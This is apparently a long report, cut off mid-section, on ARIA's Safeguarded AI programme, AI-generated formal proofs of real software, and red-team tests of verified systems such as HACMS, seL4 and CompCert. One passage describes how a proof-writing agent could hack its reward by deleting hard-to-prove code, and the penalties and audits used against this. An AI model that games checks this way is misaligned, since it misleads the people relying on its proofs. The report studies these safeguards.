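The conclusion depends heavily on the chance of an accident, which Dalrymple set at 0.6 percent with guarantees and 50 percent without. He chose 50 percent as the least confident assumption and did not estimate it from evidence. If the figure were below about 34 percent and the rest of the table stayed the same, racing would be the better choice even against a side that accepted guarantees. The stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off with an agreement but each has a reason to break it. Dalrymple's sensitivity analysis shows the same kind of change. A working power-grid controller could persuade governments that guarantees are affordable, but they would also have to believe that ordinary AI is very dangerous.

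### Two cancellations

Applications for the £18 million closed on 1 October 2025. On 28 November ARIA published an interview in which Dalrymple explained why it would not award the money. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, were consistent with this. He now expected general-purpose models to soon have many of the needed abilities without ARIA's help, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be worth funding.

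He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools, which would now be used for software and hardware verification as well as physical control. Dalrymple named a verified firewall for connections over the open internet as a likely way to demonstrate the tools. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires, but many now rely on the internet.

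His forecast about proofs has been largely correct. General-purpose models produced the Eureka and VeriContest results of 2026. But ARIA wanted the organisation to do more than produce proofs. Those benchmarks do not measure whether a general-purpose model can write a faithful model of a power grid, or train a controller that provably respects it.

Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of physical applications, for a different reason. It had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general chat service. ARIA wrote that faster progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". It did not say which models it had in mind, but the logic is fairly clear. Gatekeepers reduce the danger to everyone if developers release their most dangerous systems only through them, but if anyone can use such a system directly,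 a gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to have one.

That hypothesis was about what AI developers would release and had no bearing on whether a gatekeeper can run a power grid safely. ARIA did not suggest that the pilots had failed. It let them finish and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. One pilot team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

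Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as director. By then ARIA had a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher. She had earlier led HACMS, the American programme that ARIA cites as proof that verified software can withstand expert attackers.

### Scope, scale and no fixed finishing line

Ammann published the second thesis in May 2026. It no longer depends on governments agreeing to use gatekeepers. She hopes instead that working systems will gradually change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies believe they can demand.

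She measures progress by scope and scale. Scope extends from discrete states to continuous ones, from certain outcomes to probabilities, and from software alone to software that runs on real chips and controls real machines. Scale extends from toy examples to whole components, and then to software that people maintain, change and attack. A proof about a small model of a chemical plant would extend only the scope, while a verified web browser would extend only the scale.

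These axes indicate the direction of progress but set no endpoint. In 2025 ARIA had published dates by which particular things should exist. Ammann's thesis sets no such dates, and she intends to regularly revise what counts as ambitious, because nobody can forecast well what AI will soon be able to prove. This is reasonable in a field where benchmark scores can rise from 14 to 100 percent within five months, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to say that the programme has missed a target.

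The thesis still includes physical control, to be attempted once the tools mature. Ammann also lists an assumption she plans to keep checking, that AI agents will be reliable and steerable. The approach does not require anyone to trust them blindly, but how much they can help still depends on both qualities, and she is unsure whether these will hold through 2030.

### The 2026 call

On 20 May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million, more than twice what it had planned for the cancelled applications phase. ARIA hypothesises that formal methods, with AI doing much of the work, can make highly reliable cyber defence practical at scale.

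ARIA argues for starting with cybersecurity because a defender can, in principle, describe everything an attacker might do by sending bits through wires. If a specification covers every way the software may behave, and a proof shows that the software stays within it, such an attacker has no flaw left to exploit. The argument doesn't cover deceiving employees, misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers or physical leaks such as a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks.

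The danger is also growing quickly. ARIA cites a flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, one of the most carefully secured operating systems. The 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting applications, Ammann argues that AI helps attackers and defenders about equally in finding such flaws, but defenders must then install a repair on systems they often cannot switch off. A proof that rules out a whole class of flaws would end the race between attackers and defenders over that class.

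The call has two tracks. Between three and six Blue Teams, with roughly £2.5 to £3.5 million each, will build security software and prove its most important properties. One independent Red Team, with £2 to £3 million, will try to break it. The work runs in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks each Blue Team builds and verifies a component, while the Red Team watches.
2. For one week the Red Team attacks it and documents every successful break so that others can reproduce it.
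3. In the last week the Blue Team studies the report and agrees on the next target with ARIA.

The Red Team looks for what the proof leaves out, such as a real attack that nobody listed. Suggested targets include software that guards the networks of critical infrastructure, the systems that run AI models, and proof checkers. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs. ARIA will also judge teams on whether anyone is likely to adopt the result, which keeps part of the original test of whether organisations would use verified systems.

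The teams were due to start on 1 September 2026, so the earliest Red Team reports could have arrived around 20 October, but ARIA has published none. On 3 December ARIA was still promising on its funding page to announce the successful applicants "in the coming months". According to Innovate UK Business Connect, a further round for Blue Teams closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November, but ARIA's *Funding* page still lists the call as open.

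### What became of the dates

The milestones in the next table come from the calls of 2024 and 2025. Several depended on one another, so cancelling the machine-learning award also left other teams without the customer they were to build their tools for.

| Milestone | Planned for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The machine-learning organisation approves the requirements for the tools | May 2026 | ARIA never funded the organisation |
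| ARIA chooses two to four physical application areas | July 2026 | Cancelled |
| Theorists hand over the full modelling, specification and proof language | September 2026 | ARIA still described it as a future output late that month |
| Engineers finish the platform and its interfaces | August or September 2027 | In progress, for a wider range of uses |
| Application teams deliver products or real pilots | End of 2027 | Verified security software instead, by the end of November 2027 |
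| An operator uses a safeguarded system in practice (stretch goal) | 2028 | No funded phase leads to it |

The theory work has changed least. In late September, ARIA's *Funded projects* page showed at least eleven theory projects still active, on subjects such as proof certificates for random processes and ways to combine different kinds of models.

None of the three objections that Dalrymple set out to answer has been tested. ARIA never funded the organisation that was to train a certified controller and compare it with uncertified ones, or the phase that was to put a certified controller into operation. Nor has it shown that experts outside mathematics can use its language to specify safety in the real world, though that work continues. The demonstrations that were supposed to encourage international agreement never took place, so the argument about such agreement also went untested.

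### Adaptation or retreat?

ARIA can make a good case that it adapted well. It had set aside only £1 million for preparing machine-learning proposals, and it stopped before committing the other £18 million. If it had gone ahead, it might have spent two years building abilities that any research team could soon rent. The new plan should also produce evidence much sooner, because an independent attacker tests each team's work every eight weeks. The old plan's decisive comparison with existing operations was due at the end of 2027.

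The case that ARIA retreated rests mostly on its own statements. In 2024 it passed over verified software because people already thought it possible, and two years later it made software the main test. Software also avoids the hardest parts of the original plan, which were writing a mathematical model of a physical system that people's safety would depend on and showing that a certified controller can outperform an uncertified one. If AI is improving faster than expected, the physical demonstrations may also have become easier, which would be a reason to attempt them.

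ARIA's best reply is that between 2024 and 2026 the question changed from whether anyone could verify important software to whether people can do so quickly and cheaply enough to matter. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years. Four people working for six weeks put in less than half a person-year. If a Blue Team verified something comparable in one cycle and the Red Team could not break it, that would be a new result, even without a physical world model.

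The programme dropped the machine-learning award because it expected general-purpose AI to improve quickly. So far that expectation looks right for proofs, but it is still unsettled for world models and controllers. The programme dropped the physical applications because of a judgement about where the danger is most urgent. That may have been the right choice, but it provides no evidence on whether gatekeepers work for physical systems, and it leaves the programme without the experiment that would have provided some. Ammann has left open the possibility of another call for applications in 2027, when the programme ends.

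## What real software has AI proved correct?

In 2009 researchers in Sydney finished a proof that the C code of the seL4 operating-system kernel does what its specification requires. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, plus about 600 lines of assembly language that were assumed to be correct. The proof is about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for every line of C. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at about two person-years to build the kernel and twenty to verify it, and other counts go as high as 27. Hardly any ordinary software project could fund that much work.

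AI agents now write much longer proofs. In October 2026 Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) gives their total length as 180 million lines. In November Google DeepMind published 6.5 million lines about the encryption in the messaging app Signal. But the theorems differ greatly from seL4's and from each other. Anthropic's model mostly proved that particular test programs never crash. Google DeepMind's agents proved that a small program built on Signal's code protects messages against certain kinds of attacker.

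### From fuzz test to theorem

Anthropic and Theorem took their specifications from tests that already existed. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source libraries. Each library needs a fuzz harness, a short function that takes a string of bytes and hands it to the library. For an image library, it might look like this:

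```
fuzz_test(bytes):
    image = decode(bytes)
    if image exists: discard(image)
```

A fuzzer can run this function billions of times and still test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The corresponding theorem covers every input below 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. For each one, the program must end normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion.

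Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the method as a response to AI systems that easily find and exploit bugs. Lim and colleagues describe how it works:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one executable for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. It also adds run-time checks that turn many hidden memory errors into visible crashes.
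2. A tool combines the executable with Theorem's formal description of RISC-V and of Linux processes, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's checking core accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the repaired executable, and Claude tries to prove that one.

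Nobody has to write anything new for the specification, because the developers already wrote the harness for another purpose and the rest is generated mechanically. The theorem also covers every response that the model allows Linux to give and every way the program's data may be laid out in memory. The 64 MB limit is a setting that anyone can raise by regenerating the theorem, but the agent then has to prove the new version.

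An agent that is allowed to repair the program can hack its reward by removing the difficult parts, because what remains is easy to prove safe. The scoring therefore penalises changes to the code and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects. The system also logs every change for people to audit.

### What the proofs found

Claude produced proofs for 239 entry points (separate fuzz tests) in the 123 libraries. A typical executable has about 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of 600,000 lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

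The attempt also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try because long inputs slow them down. A prover cannot skip these cases and gets stuck on them, much as someone proving the absolute-value function correct gets stuck on the lowest 64-bit number. One of the bugs, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, is now listed in the public register of security flaws.

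Finding a bug this way is useful even if nobody relies on the finished proof. The flaw is in the library's source code, so fixing it can also help people who run the library on other processors.

Some of the theorems cover more than the absence of crashes. A harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original input. A proof that this harness never fails also shows that the library recovers the original data on that path. Anthropic used a much more demanding specification for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a common compression library. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the code correct against the published standard for the zlib format. Claude also used Rust and the verifier Verus to write an interpreter for part of the Python language.

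Lim and colleagues say the token cost of writing proofs is one of the things that must fall before verification can become as routine as fuzzing. (AI companies charge for their models by the token, a unit of text.) Many libraries share the same underlying code, so agents could save some of this cost by reusing proofs.

### One test is not the whole library

A fuzz harness usually calls a library in one fixed way, and the theorem covers only the calls that the harness makes. Lim and colleagues, a group in Singapore that has worked on fuzzing for a decade, illustrate the problem with a small example library. Its function for reading data in pieces works roughly like this:

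```
read(file, n):
    if file.position >= file.size: return nothing
    if n > file.size: n = file.size
    copy n bytes, starting at file.position
    file.position = file.position + n
```

The third line should limit n to the bytes remaining, `file.size - file.position`. The harness opens a file, reads once and closes it. The position is 0 on that read, so the two limits are equal and the error has no effect. An agent can therefore prove that the harness never crashes on any input up to 64 MB.

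Suppose another program opens a 64-byte file and reads 40 bytes twice, as the library's designers intended. The second read starts at byte 40. Since 40 is less than 64, the function copies another 40 bytes, although only 24 remain. The last 16 come from whatever lies beyond the file in memory. The library was therefore unsafe even though the theorem was true.

To see how much this matters in practice, Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. They measured the share of each library's public functions that its harness calls, and did the same for new harnesses of their own.

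| Library | Purpose | Functions the fuzz harness calls | Functions the new harness calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| cgif | Writes GIF images | 100% | 100% |
| zlib | Compresses data | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| zstd | Compresses data | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| cJSON | Reads and writes JSON | 6.5% | 100% |
| Varnish | Stores web pages for faster delivery | 0.7% | 71.7% |
| Average of all 29 | | 22.1% | 89.3% |

The low average somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a harness for cJSON may run much of the library's code by calling a single function that reads a whole document. But full coverage would not have caught the bug above, since that harness already called all three of the library's functions and missed the bug because it never called one of them twice.

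The new harnesses treat the input bytes as a list of instructions such as open, read and close. A group of AI agents first works out the library's rules from its code and documentation, for example that a program may read a file only while it is open. The harness then allows any sequence of calls that follows the rules, so a proof about the harness would cover every program that uses the library properly. Lim and colleagues extracted 234 such ordering rules. They checked the harnesses by hand, which took only light inspection, and rewrote none of them.

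They published the harnesses as challenges and did not prove them safe. The proofs would be harder because the library's state now persists through an arbitrarily long series of calls. In the example, an agent would have to discover and prove that the position never exceeds the file's size, whatever calls came before. The harnesses have already exposed new bugs in ordinary testing.

Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which encrypt internet traffic and are among the libraries where a proof would be most valuable. Each has more than 2,000 public functions, and the researchers thought a harness for that many would be too large for people to review properly. That review matters because defective specifications are common even for small benchmark problems, as the CLEVER audit showed.

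The proofs also concern executables that few people use. Anthropic acknowledges that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different standard C library loaded at startup. Compiling the same source code for another processor produces different machine instructions, which the theorem doesn't cover. The model also doesn't cover multithreaded programs.

### Signal's encryption, down to machine instructions

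Google DeepMind began with the security properties that Signal's users rely on. When two people first make contact, their devices use a handshake called PQXDH to agree on a secret key. A procedure called the Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as the conversation continues. Both include defences against future quantum computers, which could break older methods of exchanging keys. The proofs cover four properties:

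- Handshake secrecy means that an eavesdropper cannot learn the key the two devices agreed on.
- Authentication means that a message accepted as coming from Alice really came from her.
- Forward secrecy means that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security means that after a temporary theft of keys, the conversation can become secret again once the devices have exchanged fresh ones.

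Cryptographers usually prove such properties about a protocol on paper, but a program can still implement a sound protocol incorrectly. For example, if a programmer leaves out the line that rejects invalid signatures, the program will accept forged messages.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) connected the paper properties to the compiled machine code of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol, for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design found in most phones. They call these the first proofs to do so for the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation.

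An AI agent wrote the specifications in Lean with guidance from people. A team of other agents then searched for proofs on its own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The paper reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, but Google DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), says "over three million".

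The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the formal description of the processor. There is only one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but together the trusted lines are nearly three times the length of seL4's code. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours to read them all.

### Which attackers, and which program?

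EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives more detail about the limits. The verified program is a small command-line tool, linked with libsignal, that sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages. The proofs do not cover all of libsignal, let alone the Signal app with its screens, notifications and backups. They also leave out key generation. If a device produced predictable keys, an attacker could guess them, and the proofs about how the program uses keys would give no protection.

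Google DeepMind used two standard kinds of cryptographic proof. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can read an encrypted message without the key, but that the attacker can do anything else with messages that the model's rules allow. A computational proof, which is more realistic, treats the attacker as a program with limited computing power and bounds its chance of success. It has to assume that the basic cryptographic operations are secure, because nobody has proved that they are.

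The computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof of handshake secrecy addresses quantum attackers who record an encrypted conversation today and hope to decrypt it years later. It does not bound the chance that a quantum computer could break the underlying operations.

To test the specifications, the team put two historical bugs back into copies of the program. The agents proved that each bug violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This resembles the mutation tests for sorting, but alters whole programs instead of outputs. Two known bugs are a small sample, and they do not directly test the computational theorems.

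The effort took four weeks, and the agents flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for closer human review. If all nine coauthors had worked on it full time, that would be about two-thirds of a person-year. This rough figure excludes computing, any earlier work on the agents, and years of earlier work by Signal and by cryptographers, who had already written down what the protocol is supposed to guarantee.

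### Verification on other machines

Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 are working on proofs about compiled programs for x86, the processor design in most laptops and servers. They began in mid-September 2026 and published their first results six weeks later. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says theirs is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an x86 Linux program that includes glibc, the usual C library on Linux.

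Even a simple program is difficult to verify in this setting. Before the program's main part begins, glibc runs a long start-up sequence and picks fast routines for the processor. The routine it picks for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The equivalent routine in musl, the simpler C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps on RISC-V.

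The theorem has many conditions. The processor must match the one on Zellic's test machine, Linux must grant certain requests for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the main part of the program ends in a specified way, but it allows a crash during start-up. Zellic calls the release a research preview. It covers a few small programs, whereas Anthropic and Theorem covered over a hundred libraries.

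All three projects verify machine code, so they do not have to trust the compiler that produced it. Other teams work on the source code, which is easier to reason about. *Signal Shot*, for example, is a separate plan to translate Signal's Rust code into Lean and prove it correct there. Its announcement describes an earlier success in which a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib in Lean, passed the test suite, and proved this theorem:

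*decompress(compress(data)) = data, for all data smaller than 1 GB*

Two functions that only copied their input would satisfy the theorem too, so the test suite still matters. The proof also relies on the software that runs Lean programs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer's account of fuzzing the verified zlib, reports a buffer overflow in that software.

Harmonic, a company that builds AI provers, has extended its work from mathematics to C programs and hardware designs. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) cites this as an early sign that such provers have economic value. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean very different things when they call a system "formally verified".

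### How much cheaper has it become?

Google DeepMind spent two-thirds of a person-year and the seL4 team spent twenty person-years, but they achieved different things. The seL4 team proved that a whole kernel follows a detailed description of its behaviour, and had to build many of its own methods and tools. A smaller project allows a better comparison because it comes with an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI.

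Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The borrow checker prevents one part of a program from changing data while another part is using it. The 39,000-line verification took 27 working days, according to slides from the organisation behind the Lean proof assistant (Lean, 2026). The informal estimate without AI was five to six months, which would make the work roughly four to five times faster with Claude. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. Reasoning about function calls, for instance, took two days.

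Proofs can also begin before there is any program. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how the company modelled a blockchain's rules for account balances in Rocq, using only a written description. The company found the first bug within a few weeks, while proving fee solvency, which concerns whether accounts can pay their fees. That proof was about the model, and the company later proved that the actual C++ function was equivalent to it. If proofs took less work, early checks like this could become more common, though someone would still have to decide what the design is meant to achieve.

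The remaining human work is mostly reading and deciding. *libshrincs* (2026) presents a C cryptography library intended for Bitcoin, with a security proof that extends to the C code. Language models wrote most of the proof under human guidance. The developer then wrote a tutorial for reviewers who have never used the proof assistant Rocq, to help them judge whether the definitions and assumptions match the scheme and whether the final security bound is useful.

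Some of the remaining work can also be shared between programs. A team that builds a good formal model of x86 can use it for every x86 program, and can reuse the proof checker too. But the team usually has to write a new specification of what each program should do, unless an existing artefact such as a fuzz harness can take its place.

### Comparing the autumn results

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind | Zellic and V12 |
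|---|---|---|---|
| Main property | No crash, memory error or failed assertion for inputs below 64 MB | Four security properties of Signal's protocol | Every run that reaches the main part ends as specified |
| What the proofs cover | 239 RISC-V test programs | One ARM command-line program using libsignal | A few small x86 programs |
| Source of the specification | Existing fuzz harnesses | An AI agent guided by people | Written for the project |
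| Trusted base | Harnesses, theorem statements, RISC-V and Linux models, Rocq | 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, cryptographic assumptions, Lean | x86 and Linux model, theorem statements, conditions on the machine, Lean |
| Human work | Building the system, auditing repairs | Four weeks, including guidance on specifications | Six weeks to the first release, with expert guidance |
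| Use so far | Bug repairs; the verified executables are not the ones most people run | Greater confidence at Signal in code it already uses | Research preview |

Reusing existing tests let Anthropic and Theorem cover many libraries with little human work, but it also gave them weak specifications. Google DeepMind's specifications capture much more of what users care about, but they cover only one program. Signal's protocol was also an unusually good subject because its security goals already had precise definitions. Most software has neither a precise definition of its purpose nor a team of cryptographers to write one.

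Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the work had increased his confidence in the privacy that Signal's code provides, which is evidence that the developers found it useful. Long-term use will also depend on maintenance, because every update produces a new executable that the old theorem does not cover. Agents will have to repair the proofs about as often as developers release new versions.

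### Which parts of the framework do these projects use?

All three use a full formal proof, the strongest kind of verifier in the 2024 framework, and show that untrusted AI systems can write such proofs for real software. Checking a proof before a program runs is a form of gatekeeping, but a gatekeeper for a power grid would also have to allow or block commands while the grid was operating.

The world model in these projects describes a processor and an operating system. It can be very accurate because engineers design processors to follow written rules. The Signal proofs also include an intelligent attacker, which Omohundro considers essential for safety in an adversarial world. But the attacker can act only in the ways the model describes, so the proofs do not cover attacks such as tricking a user into handing over an unlocked phone.

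None of the models describes a physical process, such as how fast water warms in a tank or how a power grid responds when a line fails. The specifications don't mention harm to people either. The security properties come closest, since a leaked message can hurt someone, but the theorems are about keys and messages, not the consequences of a leak.

The programs are also ordinary software, and none of the theorems is about Claude or Gemini, or about how either model would behave if it controlled something. Verified software can still protect the computers that run AI systems, and the most relevant theorems for that would be about access controls and the barriers between programs. Anthropic's no-crash proofs rule out one common way of getting past such barriers, but only in the executables and uses they cover.

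## What happens when verified systems are attacked or tested?

In the best-documented attacks and bug hunts on verified systems, the failures came from something assumed without proof, such as the correctness of the surrounding code, the description of the processor, or the proof checker. But the tests differ greatly in how long people spent on them and what they were allowed to try.

### The HACMS vehicles

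DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran the HACMS programme to find out whether software built with formal methods could withstand remote attackers. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe three 18-month phases. The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles, one open to everyone in the programme and one with restricted access. The aircraft pair consisted of a small open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

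In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, including its flight control and radio communications. The new software had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and kept most of the original features. They proved that it is memory-safe, which rules out a large class of common attacks. They also proved that it ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motors.

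The programme's Red Team of professional attackers tested the vehicles before the work began and after each of the first two phases. The last row of the table describes a demonstration at the end of the programme.

| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work, all vehicles | Six weeks, with all documents and source code | Serious flaws in every vehicle; they took over the quadcopter in flight |
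| After phase 1, quadcopter | Six weeks, with all documents and source code | They found no way in |
| After phase 2, quadcopter and helicopter | The same, plus administrator rights on part of the mission computer | They found no remote way in, and could not get out of that part or disturb the flight |
| After phase 3, helicopter | Malware loaded by a disloyal mechanic or hidden in a new camera | The helicopter stayed inside its permitted zone |

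The first success is weaker evidence for the value of proofs than it seems. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and the researchers changed its processor, operating system and programming language as well as adding proofs. Requiring valid credentials for every command would have stopped many attackers without any proofs.

The second phase is better evidence. Nobody can replace all the software on a real aircraft, so the researchers included some unverified software. The mission computer ran the seL4 kernel, which divided it into two partitions. One held the verified code that talks to the ground station, and the other ran Linux and a camera application. The Red Team started inside the Linux partition and could run any code there. During one flight it launched a full attack and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter flew on normally. The helicopter's safety pilot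 noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

DARPA did not give the same team an unverified kernel that does the same job, so the test can't show how much of the protection came from the proof and how much from dividing the computer in two. The researchers also assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attacks that needed physical access. The theorem about valid messages covers only messages that arrive, so jamming the radio could still block them.

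### seL4 since then

In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal a drone that ran on the seL4 kernel, and none succeeded, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026). Heiser, one of the kernel's creators, adds that it now runs in national security systems and in electric cars that the Chinese company NIO has sold since 2024.

Heiser also acknowledges that the proofs assume that the kernel's assembly code and start-up code are correct and that the researchers correctly understand how the hardware behaves. The proofs don't cover timing channels, through which a program can learn a secret from how long an operation takes. They apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. The seL4 project therefore still tests its verified kernel, partly to check the code that the proofs assume is correct.

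What the proofs cover also depends on the processor and the version of seL4. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in August 2026. In June it proved the version for mixed-criticality systems correct on RISC-V. That version lets vital tasks share a processor with less important ones, as cars require. Its proof for Arm is still to come. A product can therefore run a version of seL4 that the best-known theorems do not yet cover.

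No one appears to have published an attempt to break seL4 with a current AI model, though ARIA's Red Team may eventually attack comparable targets. The closest comparison is with Linux, which is unverified. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a single automated run that confirmed 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user of a Linux machine gain greater privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

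If an AI attacked seL4 in the same way and found no such flaws, the kernel's small size could explain the result without the proof. Linux has about 40 million lines of code, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, and seL4 has about 10,000. Linux had one such flaw for every 42,000 lines, so an equally flawed kernel of seL4's size would contain about a quarter of one.

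A search for bugs of any kind would be more informative. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code, so an unverified kernel of this size would have between 10 and 30. If a capable model searched thoroughly and found none in the C code, the result would be hard to attribute to chance.

### Three years of random programs

The best comparison between verified and ordinary software comes from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing eleven compilers.

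Csmith is a tool that writes random C programs. Each program does some arithmetic and prints a number that summarises the result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran every version and compared the numbers. If two numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the one whose result differs from the rest is probably at fault. This method doesn't require a list of correct answers, but each program must have exactly one meaning. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, so much of Csmith's code exists to avoid them.

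Yang and colleagues reported 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The commercial ones did both within a few hours.

One of the eleven was CompCert, whose developer had proved in Rocq (then called Coq) that its core preserves a program's meaning. Csmith found errors there too. One of the test functions returned the value of this comparison:

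```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The part in brackets is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0 because the front end, which reads the source code and was not yet verified, got the sign rules wrong. The verified core then faithfully translated the wrong program. Five similar bugs were also in the front end.

Two more bugs came from the mathematical description of the PowerPC processor. One field in an instruction holds only 16 bits, but the description left out this limit, so CompCert could produce numbers too big to fit. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected these instructions, so nobody would have run them.

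The middle of the compiler, which rearranges programs to make them faster, accounted for 49 of the GCC bugs and 75 of those in LLVM. In CompCert this part was verified, and Csmith found no mistranslations there in about six years of processor time. After Yang and colleagues reported their findings, CompCert's developer extended the proof to cover some of the rules that the front end had got wrong. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer find any mistranslations in the development version.

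This is strong evidence because Csmith, which was tuned to test the middle of a compiler, kept finding bugs in that part of the other compilers. CompCert performs fewer optimisations, which may explain some of the difference. Fisher and colleagues report that the programs it compiles run 12 percent slower than GCC's at a common setting. Csmith also left out recursion, floating-point numbers and several other features of C. But CompCert was a full, usable compiler, and performing fewer optimisations seems unlikely to explain a complete absence of errors on its own.

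### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several servers that must keep their data consistent even when messages get lost or a server crashes. Such systems are hard to design correctly, which makes them an attractive subject for proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. For more than eight months, they read the code, disrupted the network and the file system while the servers ran, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

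Researchers found 16 bugs in verified systems, including Verdi and Chapar. Eleven were in the shim layer, the small amount of code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. For example, the Verdi server could only handle requests that arrived in one piece. Networks often split requests, and the server crashed when it tried to read the first part. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the program sent messages in a way that can lose or repeat them. A repeated message could restore old data, so that a user saw the reply to a request but not the request.

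Three bugs were in the verification tools. The worst could make IronFleet's build tool report that any program had passed, even one that asserted a contradiction. If the prover crashed, the tool read the line showing no errors and stopped before the next line, which showed the crash. The core of the prover was not at fault.

The other two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues removed the protection against duplicates by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers agreed that the specification allowed duplicates but did not consider this a bug, because they had never meant to rule them out. A check in a test program for Chapar could never fail, because it repeated a condition that the program had already established.

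Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, and found none. They contrast this with widely used unverified systems, where people do report protocol bugs. However, only 12 of the 555 known bugs they sampled from four such systems were protocol bugs. At that rate, 16 bugs would include about 0.35 protocol bugs on average, so the contrast is only weak evidence that verification prevents them. The months they spent searching the protocols without finding a mistake are better evidence.

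IronFleet had the least unverified code and no shim bugs. The connecting layers usually had only a few hundred lines, so developers can test them thoroughly. Tests that Fonseca and colleagues built for the boundary between verified and unverified parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### An AI attacks AI-written code

People wrote and verified all of those systems, but in early 2026 ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using Claude to attack lean-zip that April.

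The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up early if it knew the code was verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, testing the program on about 105 million inputs. It also wrote 48 test files by hand, modelled on known flaws in the original zlib.

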